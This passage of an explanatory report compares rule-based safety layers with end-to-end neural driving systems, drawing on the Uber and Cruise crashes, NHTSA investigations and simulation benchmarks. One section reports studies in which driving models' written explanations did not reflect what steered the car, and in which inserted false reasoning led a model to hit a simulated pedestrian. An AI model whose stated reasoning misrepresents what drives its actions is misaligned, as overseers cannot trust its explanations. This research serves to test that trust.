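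A rule is fairly easy to test on its own. A tester can feed the red-light rule every colour and a range of speeds, and the same inputs will give the same results next year. But the rule can pass every test and still be wrong on the street, for instance when a police officer at a crash site waves traffic through a red light. Engineers can write an exception, but a neural network will have to recognise the officer's gestures. Waymo also uses its vision-language model for this, although it says such models are too slow to control the car in real time.

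Waymo's AI-based validation layer makes it hard to separate rules from networks. Waymo says the layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". Some of its checks need only arithmetic, such as whether a planned curve is too tight for the car's speed. Checking whether the plan gives way to a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb takes judgement, and a trained network may well do that better than a formula. But engineers can't read a trained network the way they read a rule, so they have to test it on large amounts of data, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

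A learned checker can still be useful as a second opinion if it makes different mistakes from the policy. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous plan on one trip in 10,000, and the checker misses one dangerous plan in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous plan gets through on one trip in a million. But if half of the dangerous plans involve something that neither network can detect, one gets through about every 20,000 trips, and the checker has only halved the risk. Two networks trained on the same company's driving data could easily share blind spots like this, so for a layer such as Waymo's, independence from the policy matters more than whether it uses rules.

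The companies' best argument is probably that they can test parts separately. Bagnell asks what engineers should do about a truck that fails to move off at a green light. With a single undivided network, they can only collect more examples, retrain and hope that fixes the problem. Aurora's engineers can look at the system's internal predictions and see whether it missed the light, misread the colour, predicted that another car would run a red light, or simply made a bad decision. They can then fix and retest the part at fault.

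Testing the parts separately also needs much less data. If there are ten kinds of traffic light view, ten kinds of cross traffic and ten kinds of pedestrian behaviour, testing every combination takes 1,000 cases, whereas testing each part on its own takes 30. This assumes the parts don't affect each other, which is only roughly true. A tall lorry in the cross traffic can hide the light, so a detector that passes all ten of its own tests may still fail.

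Bagnell acknowledges that there are limits to how far anyone can look inside. A person can say "I thought the light was red" without being able to explain why, and much the same is true of a network that detects lights. The parts of Waymo's model also exchange embeddings as well as readable objects, so the object list could be correct while the trajectory depends on something in the embeddings that isn't on the list. Checking the list is still useful, but it doesn't prove that the car acted on it.

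A learned policy can pick up rolling stops from human drivers without anyone at the company having chosen them. If engineers write a rule that the car must stop fully, they have made a decision that a regulator can ask about. The braking rates in RSS are also decisions of this kind. Urmson argues that the public and regulators won't accept the technology unless such decisions are open to question.

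But this covers only a small part of driving. Urmson notes that the traffic code doesn't tell a driver how quickly to slow down after another car cuts in. Aurora's trucks learn that from expert drivers. Anyone who wants to know why a truck braked as hard as it did will have to look at a large set of recordings and a training method, much as they would with an end-to-end system.

### The braking that Uber held back

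The best-known example of a missing override comes from a modular system that Uber was testing in 2018. On the evening of 18 March, one of the test cars, a Volvo XC90 with an operator in the driver's seat, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

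| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Radar detected Herzberg and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 72 | Lidar labelled her an unknown object, and the software predicted she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 | The label switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 72 | The label changed to bicycle |
| 1.5 | 70 | The label changed back to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around it |
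| 1.2 | 70 | The label changed to bicycle, fully in the car's path, and it was too late to steer around |
| 0.2 | 65 | The software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 63 | The operator turned the wheel |

The software detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop comfortably. But whenever its label for an object changed, it discarded the object's past positions, so it kept losing track of her movement across the road. Its designers had also made no allowance for jaywalkers, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

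The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber's design then suppressed braking for one second, while the operator had a chance to take over and the software checked whether the hazard was real. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The car didn't warn the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the software still couldn't avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

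At the start of that second, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, going by the speeds in the NTSB's timeline. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 70 km/h in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so if the car had braked then, it might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed than 63 km/h.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no mechanism for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on, and found that it would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations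 the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

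The crash is strong evidence for an independent override but much weaker evidence for hand-written rules, because people at Uber had designed both the one-second delay and the step that discarded past positions. An engineer could have read either and found it reasonable. A short delay does prevent needless emergency stops, and the danger became clear only when a situation triggered both.

Because the system could be inspected, investigators could see after the crash what label and predicted path the software had given Herzberg at each moment, and Uber could change the parts responsible. Its revised software kept an object's past positions when the label changed, and braked as hard as its limits allowed even when it could no longer avoid a crash. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. With a single network, investigators would have had the sensor data and the trajectory, but little information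 about how the software got from one to the other.

### Can a network explain its own driving?

Some newer networks, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, write a short explanation of the situation and output a trajectory. Nvidia's Alpamayo models, for example, might write that the car is moving right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of its lane. Nvidia's *LLM Info* says this makes driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". If that is right, companies could have a readable system without hand-writing any of its parts.

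A driving model's text explains its decision only if the text helps to determine the trajectory. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, warns that some of them produce the text and the trajectory separately from the same visual information. The text may then be a plausible story about a decision the network reached in another way. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. The usual test is to change the text, keep everything else the same and see whether the trajectory changes to match.

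Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 samples of real driving. In a simulated driving test, the version that wrote out its reasoning scored 92.4, one that wrote none scored 92.6, and one with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.5. All three received text about the car's speed, recent path and route. That text mattered far more than the reasoning or the images, since the reasoning version scored only 79.2 without it. When the researchers replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the model still scored 92.2.

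The test may be part of why these results look so bad. If a car can score 92.5 with no cameras, carrying on as before must earn a high score in most of the scenes, which leaves reasoning little chance to help. Song and colleagues also trained these models themselves, so the results don't show that every driving model ignores its own reasoning.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that other teams had built and found that they differed sharply. In a research model called ORION, the reasoning usually agreed with the driving. Yet when the researchers inserted text, it clearly affected the car, but its meaning had very little to do with the effect. A text that made the car slow down cut its planned distance over three seconds by 0.44 metres on average, and the same words shuffled into nonsense cut it by 0.43 metres. Text that only repeated the word "depicts" cut it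 by 0.85 metres.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted reasoning. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text describing a car ahead, though the road was empty, the model drove 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. They then placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when the model generated its own reasoning. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

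An explanation is faithful only if its reasoning steers the car, so a mistake in that reasoning can cause a crash. Reasoning that doesn't steer the car avoids this danger, but engineers learn nothing reliable from reading it. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their simulator looked unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably weakened its vision and made it depend more on the text. The effects may therefore be smaller on real roads.

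In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues used footage of real driving and found a more modest effect. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning moved its trajectory 14% to 19% as much as blanking out its cameras did. In 155 scenes, the model's unedited reasoning called for a move to the left or right, but the trajectory ended up on the stated side in only 71 of them, slightly worse than a coin toss. This result may understate how well the model follows its reasoning, because many of these moves are small and a bend in the road could decide which side the trajectory ends on.

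AutoVLA, another model in the same study, drove in the direction stated in its reasoning in 187 of 202 scenes. But on the same set of scenes, changing the content of that reasoning moved the trajectory at most 8% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text altogether had a larger effect than changing it. An engineer reading the logs would probably trust AutoVLA's explanations, even though, as with ORION, they did little to cause the driving.

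The two studies of Alpamayo conflict less than their summaries suggest. Nguyen and colleagues mainly tested whether the text made the car speed up or slow down, while the poor result in Manalu and colleagues concerns left and right. Both found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its reasoning more consistently than the earlier Alpamayo R1, which did not get the same reinforcement learning. Training can apparently strengthen the connection between the reasoning and the car's actions, but that connection is still far from reliable.

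A network's reasoning could also be wrong about what matters, even if it faithfully steers the car. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect in street scenes, such as whether a visible parked car affected how the self-driving car should move. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered well were no better than the others at adjusting their trajectories when the researchers described a change to the scene.

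Companies could at least have the car check, as it drives, whether its words and its trajectory agree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this check and points out that it is difficult in practice because the text refers to things in the scene, while the trajectory is only a list of coordinates. To check a statement such as "pass the stopped truck", the monitor needs the truck's location, so it depends on perception, like the safety layers described earlier. The results for ORION and AutoVLA also suggest that agreement alone would be weak evidence that a plan is sound.

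Nvidia has since released a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, and again offers its reasoning as material for safety validation. The results above don't cover that model. According to Nvidia, the Alpamayo models are large "teachers" that run in data centres, and developers use them to train smaller models for vehicles. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that a faster model may keep the better driving that came from training on reasoning but lose the faithfulness of its explanations. Engineers would therefore need to repeat the tests on the smaller model. For now, Nvidia's design doesn't depend on the explanations being faithful, since its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing Alpamayo with independent safety checks.

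### Who gains from strict standards

The companies that argue for explicit checks also sell them, or benefit if others have to build them. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Axios reports no test results to support this, but points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt would favour Waymo, which has the longest record of testing.

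This concern applies more to some of Waymo's advice than to the rest. Waymo says there is no substitute for miles driven with nobody at the wheel, and it has more than 200 million of them. If a regulator required a long driverless record before a company could expand, new companies could spend years catching up. A requirement to check every trajectory with separate software would hinder younger or smaller developers much less, since they could write or buy that software.

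They could buy it from Nvidia, which sells the computers and the software for both of its stacks and so has a commercial reason to recommend running two. Torc likewise advertises its 20 years of writing driving rules as an advantage over newer rivals. The engineering argument may still be right, and these companies are in the best position to test it, because they know how often their rules override the network and could work out how many of the rejected plans would have been safe.

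## Why do others say the network should be left alone?

Tesla and Wayve want fewer hand-written rules around the network. Tesla threw out hundreds of thousands of lines of them, and Wayve's founders bet in 2017 that they would never need them. Both companies think a network that has learned from a huge number of streets will usually handle a new one better than a rule can. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, also objects to combining rules with learning. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast interview from late 2025, he warned that hybrids often get "the worst of both worlds", or just add cost and complexity.

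### Values that are hard to write as code

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) explained why Tesla gave up its separate modules even though they were easier to debug. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard. Braking too early makes the car slow, and braking too late makes the passengers uncomfortable. The right moment depends on the speed and the situation, and Tesla's engineers could not find a good way to write it down.

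Elluswamy's best-known example is a puddle on a two-way road. The oncoming lane is empty for a long way ahead, so the car moves into it briefly and drives around the water. An older planner would give each possible plan a penalty and choose the plan with the lowest total. If an engineer sets the penalty at 5 points for the puddle and 10 points a second for the oncoming lane, the car will always drive through the water. If the engineer cuts the lane penalty to 1 point a second, a three-second detour gets a lower total than the puddle, even just before a blind bend. The lane penalty therefore has to depend on how far the car can see. The puddle penalty should probably rise if the water might hide a pothole or the splash would soak a cyclist, and somebody has to decide by how much.

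Animals raise a similar problem. One Tesla waited for a line of chickens, including a straggler, to cross the road, although it was in no danger of hitting them. Another reversed and went around some geese that were sitting still. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy called such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley. Tesla handles them by training the network on human driving, so that it picks up what people value without anyone having to list it.

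This is a good argument against scripting all of driving, but a weaker one against a safety layer that only rejects plans. Such a layer has to check whether anything is coming the other way, which is mostly a question of distances and speeds, and it can do that without judging how much it matters to keep a cyclist dry. Woven Planet's SafetyNet had no rule against crossing a line, so it would probably have let the car go around the puddle. A layer with a flat ban on the oncoming lane would block the manoeuvre, but that is a reason to write a better rule. Even a collision check involves some value judgements, since someone has to choose the braking rates in a formula such as RSS.

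Learning from people doesn't remove these choices either. Tesla's fleet produces about 500 years of driving a day, far more than the company can store, so its engineers select what the network learns from. They have good reason to be selective, since some human drivers "do horrible things for no good reason", as Elluswamy (2026) said in a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. Deciding which drivers the network should copy is as much a value judgement as setting the penalty for driving in the oncoming lane.

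### The record of hand-engineering

Kendall also points out that in language and game-playing, systems that learned from data overtook hand-built ones, and sees the same thing happening in driving. *Understanding AI* connects Tesla's and Wayve's confidence to the "Bitter Lesson", the idea that scaling up simple designs often gives the best results. Elluswamy similarly argues that a modular system looks good in theory but can improve only so far.

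Wayve and Tesla can both point to cars that coped with places that were new or nearly new to their software. Journalists rode through Tokyo in a Nissan running Wayve's software about four months after Wayve first drove there. Tesla released its system in China without training it on any Chinese data, and Elluswamy showed a car there reversing a long way along a mountain road until an oncoming vehicle could get past. Kendall described Wayve's cars creeping forward at blind turns until the view was clear, and slowing down in fog. Engineers would have to write a lot of rules by hand to produce all of this behavior.

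The examples are impressive, but the companies chose them, and they don't show how often the network fails. A car that runs one red light in a thousand is not fit for the road, even though a chatbot that makes one serious mistake in a thousand answers may still be very useful. Kendall accepts part of this point, telling Sequoia Capital that engineers can't simply add data "and hope that hallucinations go away".

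The past success of learning is a reason to let a network propose the trajectory, which both sides now do, but it doesn't settle whether something else should be able to reject that trajectory. Waymo also trains its driving model end to end, and still puts a check after it. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop and deploy, but told Reuters "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other", according to Claims Journal.

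### How an override can spoil a good plan

A safety layer often has less information about the scene than the network does. Elluswamy calls the link between perception and planning "lossy", because a list of objects leaves out much of what the cameras recorded. Suppose the perception software calculates a 30% chance that a shape beside the road is a child, but lists only objects with a probability above 50%. A safety layer that relies on this list will treat the roadside as empty. An end-to-end network can take the uncertainty into account and slow down a little.

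Elluswamy showed a real case in which the missing detail mattered. On a highway, a car ahead of a Tesla lost control, hit the barrier and bounced back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla had started braking at roughly 4 m/s² before the other car reached the barrier. When the braking started, the other car was still moving away from the Tesla's path, so a check that only extended that car's current course would have shown no danger.

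But such a check wouldn't have stopped the Tesla from braking, either. A layer with less information than the network does harm when this leads it to reject a good plan. For example, the network might detect that a pedestrian is waving the car on, while the layer detects only a pedestrian near the kerb. A layer with less information overall can still help if it has some that the network lacks. Radar can't detect a wave, but it can measure the distance to a truck when glare from low sun hides the truck from the camera.

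Sudden braking can also surprise the driver behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), both can brake at up to 6 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If a safety layer brakes the front car as hard as it can, the driver behind needs a gap of 21 metres to avoid hitting it. If the layer brakes at 3 m/s² instead, 7 metres is enough. But the gentler stop takes 33 metres rather than 16, so the layer has to start braking sooner.

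This is awkward for the Simplex design, which leaves the network in charge until the last moment at which the backup can still recover. Waiting that long keeps false overrides rare, but it makes the overrides that do happen violent. To make them gentler, an engineer has to let the backup take over earlier, and therefore more often.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had crashes of this kind. In December 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after three reports of rear-end collisions. In each, a Cruise car had braked hard because another road user was approaching quickly from behind. The agency found 7,632 hard-braking events, which contributed to 10 crashes. Cruise recalled its software, and the agency closed the case in August 2024 (NHTSA, 2024). The braking came from Cruise's driving system as a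 whole, so the case is evidence about sudden braking in general, and a learned policy can also brake suddenly.

An override may leave the car in a situation that is unfamiliar to the network. If a safety layer halts the car with its nose over the centre line beside the stalled truck, the network has to carry on from there. Human drivers rarely stop in that position, so there will be few recordings of what to do next. Imitation learning has long been weak in unfamiliar situations, but here the safety layer has caused one. If the network's next plan is also poor, the layer will reject that too, and the car may stay where it is with traffic coming towards it.

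Engineers can reduce this problem by training the policy in simulation with the safety layer switched on, so that the network practises driving on from the positions the layer puts the car in. But this makes the network and the layer less independent. A change to the layer's rules may require retraining the network, and the network could learn to rely on the layer.

Rules also multiply. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted. Elluswamy compares fixing a modular system to whack-a-mole because each repair breaks something else. Urmson and Torc, however, make the same complaint about retraining a network.

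Tesla tries to catch such problems by replaying old failures. In one recorded case, a car came too close to someone walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Tesla ran a newer network on the same scene in a simulator that generates the camera images, and the car gave the pedestrian more room. A company with hand-written rules can run the same kind of test.

The number of rules is a bigger problem for a planner than for a safety layer. NuTonomy's estimate of about 200 rules was for planning all of a car's driving, whereas SafetyNet needed only a short list of checks. A short list will miss some dangers, but its rules are less likely to contradict each other.

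### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi then classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging the woman 20 feet while she was trapped underneath (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent identified three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and about the car's own position. These errors led the car to keep moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

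Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor crashes. A car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another collision or block an ambulance. The pull-over became dangerous because the software started it after the wrong kind of crash and nothing stopped it.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), which draws on the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent findings, adds that the car could have avoided hitting the woman in more than one way. Its software did not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit, and it lost track of her after the other car struck her. By the time it began to pull over, it no longer took into account that it had just run over what was presumably a pedestrian. One of the cameras had a partial view of her legs while the car was dragging her. Uber's software had similarly kept losing track of Elaine Herzberg.

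The crash supports Badrinarayanan's point about brittle rules. Badrinarayanan told Reuters that people stay safe in unfamiliar situations by becoming more cautious. A person who had just felt a bump and could no longer see a pedestrian would probably get out and look, but Cruise's car carried on as if there were no doubt about what had happened.

It is much less clear that a learned policy would have stayed still. Recordings of normal driving contain very few cases of a person trapped under the car, and a network can lose track of a pedestrian just as hand-written software can. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests a simple alternative, in which a car that has hit a pedestrian waits for remote confirmation before it moves. That is also a fixed rule, and it would have prevented the dragging. But it only works if the car detects that it may have hit a person,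 so a cautious version would have to cover any impact the software couldn't confidently identify.

Such a rule would leave more cars stopped in the road. When the crash happened, NHTSA was already investigating Cruise's cars for braking too hard and becoming immobilised, so the company had reason to worry about stopping for too long. But a robotaxi that moves too soon can kill someone, which is worse than needlessly holding up traffic for ten minutes.

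### Braking for nothing

The most common harm from automatic overrides is much less dramatic. Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it predicts a crash. It normally overrides a human driver rather than a network, but of the systems that millions of people already use, it is the most similar to a safety layer.

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating such a system in Honda's Accord and CR-V. By the time it expanded the investigation, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints that the cars braked when they shouldn't have, including 31 that alleged a crash and 50 that alleged an injury. The investigation covered 2.99 million vehicles, and Honda knew of 1,991 reports that might be related, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*.

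Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limits, and many owners reported that dealers had called the braking normal. In July 2026 the company offered a software update for some of the cars. Blank (2026), who manages Honda's recalls, told dealers that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration.

Few drivers write to a regulator about a crash that didn't happen, so the complaints record the system's harm and leave out most of its benefit. That makes them an unfair measure of whether the system is worth having, but they do show that a false override can be more than an annoyance.

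False overrides also become a bigger share of the total as the policy improves. Suppose a safety layer catches 90% of dangerous plans and makes one false override every 10,000 km. If the policy makes a dangerous plan every 1,000 km, the layer makes 900 useful overrides and 100 false ones over a million km. If the policy improves until it makes only one dangerous plan in that distance, the same layer makes about one useful override and still makes 100 false ones, so nearly every override interrupts good driving.

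This may be the best reason to loosen a safety layer as the network improves, but it is not a reason to remove it. If the useful override prevents a death and the 111 false ones only spill some coffee, the layer is clearly worthwhile. If even a few of the false ones cause rear-end collisions with injuries, it may not be. Anyone arguing either side needs to know how much harm a needless override does on average.

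Removing the layer wouldn't end needless braking, because the main driving software can also cause it. NHTSA (2026) investigated "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years, with reports about some 25,900 of them. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead. The cruise control and driver-assistance software caused the braking, not the separate emergency brake. Drivers usually overrode it by pressing the accelerator, and NHTSA found no collisions. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, and NHTSA closed the case that June.

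The decline may have causes other than Tesla's switch to end-to-end driving. Tesla had already released two updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, two years before version 12. The people affected may also have become less likely to report it.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

The main evidence against leaving Tesla's network alone comes from another NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, into traffic violations (NHTSA, 2025). It covers about 2.88 million cars equipped with Full Self-Driving (FSD) and began with 58 incidents, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

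| Alleged behaviour with FSD on | Complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an oncoming lane or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports fall into more than one row. Four of the six red-light crashes injured someone. In at least some of them, the car seems to have stopped completely at the red light and then driven into the intersection. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

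By December 2025, complaints had risen to 62, with 14 company crash reports and 4 media reports, according to a letter that NHTSA (2025) sent to Tesla. Electrek reported that the investigation was still running in March 2026, as were investigations into FSD's crashes in poor visibility and into how Tesla reports crashes. NHTSA does not appear to have closed or upgraded the traffic-violation case by early December 2026, so there is no official finding that the system is defective.

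Stopping at a red light is one of the easiest parts of driving to write as a rule, but the rule only helps if the car detects the light correctly. A simple check could have rejected the network's plan to drive off if the software had recognised the red light, but would have approved the plan if the software had classified the light as green. Some complaints allege that the car displayed the wrong colour. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla what the system detected before each crash and what it planned to do, so Tesla's answers could show how many of these crashes a rule would have prevented.

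The oncoming-lane cases are a particular problem for Elluswamy's puddle example. Using the oncoming lane can be good judgement, but NHTSA has reports of cars crossing a double yellow line while going straight, or turning into a road past wrong-way signs. A network that can break a rule sensibly can also break one for no good reason. Some drivers reported having little warning or time to intervene.

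More recent allegations go beyond the supervised system. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began considering a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis, which number about 1,000, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence so far is thin, with three linked videos and no reported crashes. A speed cap would be easy to add if the car knows that the school zone is active. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports the death of 82-year-old Stephen Field in New Jersey. Tesla's data confirm that the car's driver assistance was on, but that could mean either FSD or the simpler Autopilot, so the case may not involve the end-to-end network.

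Tesla responds to such cases by saying that the overall record is good. Elluswamy claimed in June 2026 that over 10 billion miles, driving with FSD had been twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually with its active safety features on. In a letter later that month, Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

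Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the network should be left alone, because it measures the network together with a person who can override it. For nearly all of those miles, a driver was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. When a driver stopped the car from running a red light, the network's mistake didn't appear in the crash statistics.

### Do Tesla and Wayve really have no safety layer?

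Tesla may have deleted the hand-written code that used to drive its cars through cities, but it kept an emergency override in the cars NHTSA examined for phantom braking. When NHTSA closed that investigation, it noted that automatic emergency braking in those cars keeps monitoring the road whether or not FSD is on. The system also gives audible and visual warnings when it intervenes.

Tesla also puts two processors in each car, each running a copy of the driving networks. They cross-check each other, and either can drive the car if the other fails. This protects well against a broken chip or a lost power supply, but much less against a bad decision, because two copies of one network will generally make the same mistake from the same images.

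Elluswamy adds that engineers can have the network output the objects, traffic lights and road edges it has detected, or an explanation of its decision in words. These outputs help with debugging, and Elluswamy suggests they also give some guarantee of safety. But in the same 2025 talk, Elluswamy called everything except the control actions "auxiliary". Unless something in the car acts on these outputs, they can help an engineer understand a mistake afterwards but can't prevent it.

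Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" next to its main model. Understanding AI looked for an explanation of how it works and couldn't find one. The closest clue was a 2024 Wayve blog post about an "Emergency Reflex", which the company trains with simulated data and can feed with information from extra sensors. Wayve's engineers also told Reuters that the system produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and uses it to identify safe paths. Kendall wants the design to be "functionally safe", which in engineering broadly means that equipment or software faults don't lead to unacceptable danger.

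So Wayve objects mostly to hand-written safety rules, not to a dedicated safety component. A learned safety component could recognise dangers that no rule covers. But if it shares training data and cameras with the main model, it could miss the same motorcycle. Wayve hasn't published enough to show how independent the two are, or whether the safety expert can reject a trajectory outright.

Both sides have reasons to exaggerate the difference. Understanding AI suggests that Tesla and Wayve play down the separate parts of their systems because investors like the idea of one large model that learns to drive. Wayve, which has raised $2.8 billion, hopes to license its software to almost any carmaker. That would be harder if each new city needed its own map and rules.

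Wayve's customers still want to know how its software makes decisions. Nissan plans to use the system in its Elgrand van in Japan by March 2028, and Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls it the "most advanced" available. But Akashi also told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions", and Nissan's engineers are still assessing whether the system's approach to safety is good enough.

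## What have experiments measured about the benefit and cost of overriding?

Both sides argue mostly from principle and from examples they picked themselves, but researchers have also compared how the same network drives with and without a rule-based layer, nearly always in simulators. The layer generally helps, though less as the network improves. These driving tests hardly ever count false overrides.

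### SafetyNet in simulation and in San Francisco

The best-known early test is Woven Planet's SafetyNet, from 2021. Vitelli and colleagues trained its policy on 300 hours of human driving, which Tesla's fleet now produces in about six seconds. They tested the policy in simulation on 80 hours of other recorded drives, with and without the safety layer.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Policy alone | With safety layer |
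|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

"Passive driving" means the car had fallen behind the recorded human driver and was going at least 5 m/s slower. Per 1,000 miles, the layer prevented about 87 collisions and added 63 spells of passive driving. On those figures, it would be worth having even if a collision were no worse than a passive spell.

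That is an unusually easy case because the policy was so poor. The collision count also includes coming within 5 cm of the road's edge, and the policy often cut corners, so many of the 91.5 collisions were probably scraped kerbs rather than crashes.

Uncomfortable braking fell by 92% here, which is surprising because sudden braking is one of the main complaints about overrides. The policy often planned jerky movements, and the layer rejected those that exceeded its limits on jerk. The reduction would be smaller with a smoother policy.

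Training on more data reduced the policy's collisions only slowly. With the layer on, collisions stayed close to zero even for policies trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues concluded that a company could safely test immature networks on the road with the layer on, which would speed up development. The layer therefore made the most difference for the worst-performing networks.

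Over more than 150 miles of driving in downtown San Francisco, the fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. Vitelli and colleagues took this as confirmation that the policy needed a safety layer, but they didn't report how many of the rejected plans would have done harm. In simulation, the layer also rejected plans that would have steered too abruptly or left too small a gap, so the car was not necessarily in danger whenever the fallback was in control. The distance was also too short to measure a crash rate, and safety drivers were aboard to prevent crashes.

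### The rule-based planner that beat the networks

Many later comparisons use nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded city driving. It tests only the planner, the part that turns a list of road users and a map into a trajectory. Each scene gets a score from 0 to 100 based on factors such as progress, comfort and safety margins. A serious failure, such as causing a collision, usually reduces the score to zero. The usual test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenes.

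*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reported that a simple rule-based planner called PDM-Closed did better on this test than the learned planners of the time. PDM-Closed makes 15 plans by combining five speeds with three positions across the lane. It assumes that other road users will keep their current velocity, simulates each plan and picks the one with the best score. It scored 92.8 even though it couldn't change lanes.

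The nuPlan test suited PDM-Closed in some ways. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) points out that PDM-Closed chooses its plan with a formula very similar to the one nuPlan uses for scoring. PDM-Closed also builds its plans with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a distance from the car ahead, and the other cars in nuPlan's reactive mode follow the same model. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warned that planners based on this model might therefore have an unfair advantage.

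*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simulated traffic with cars driven by a network that had learned from real traffic. The original traffic was strange. On a random set of scenes, a replay of the human driver's own driving scored 75.9 with the old traffic and 94.3 with the new.

| Test scenes | Planner | Formula-driven traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 |
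| Random | Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| Hard | PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
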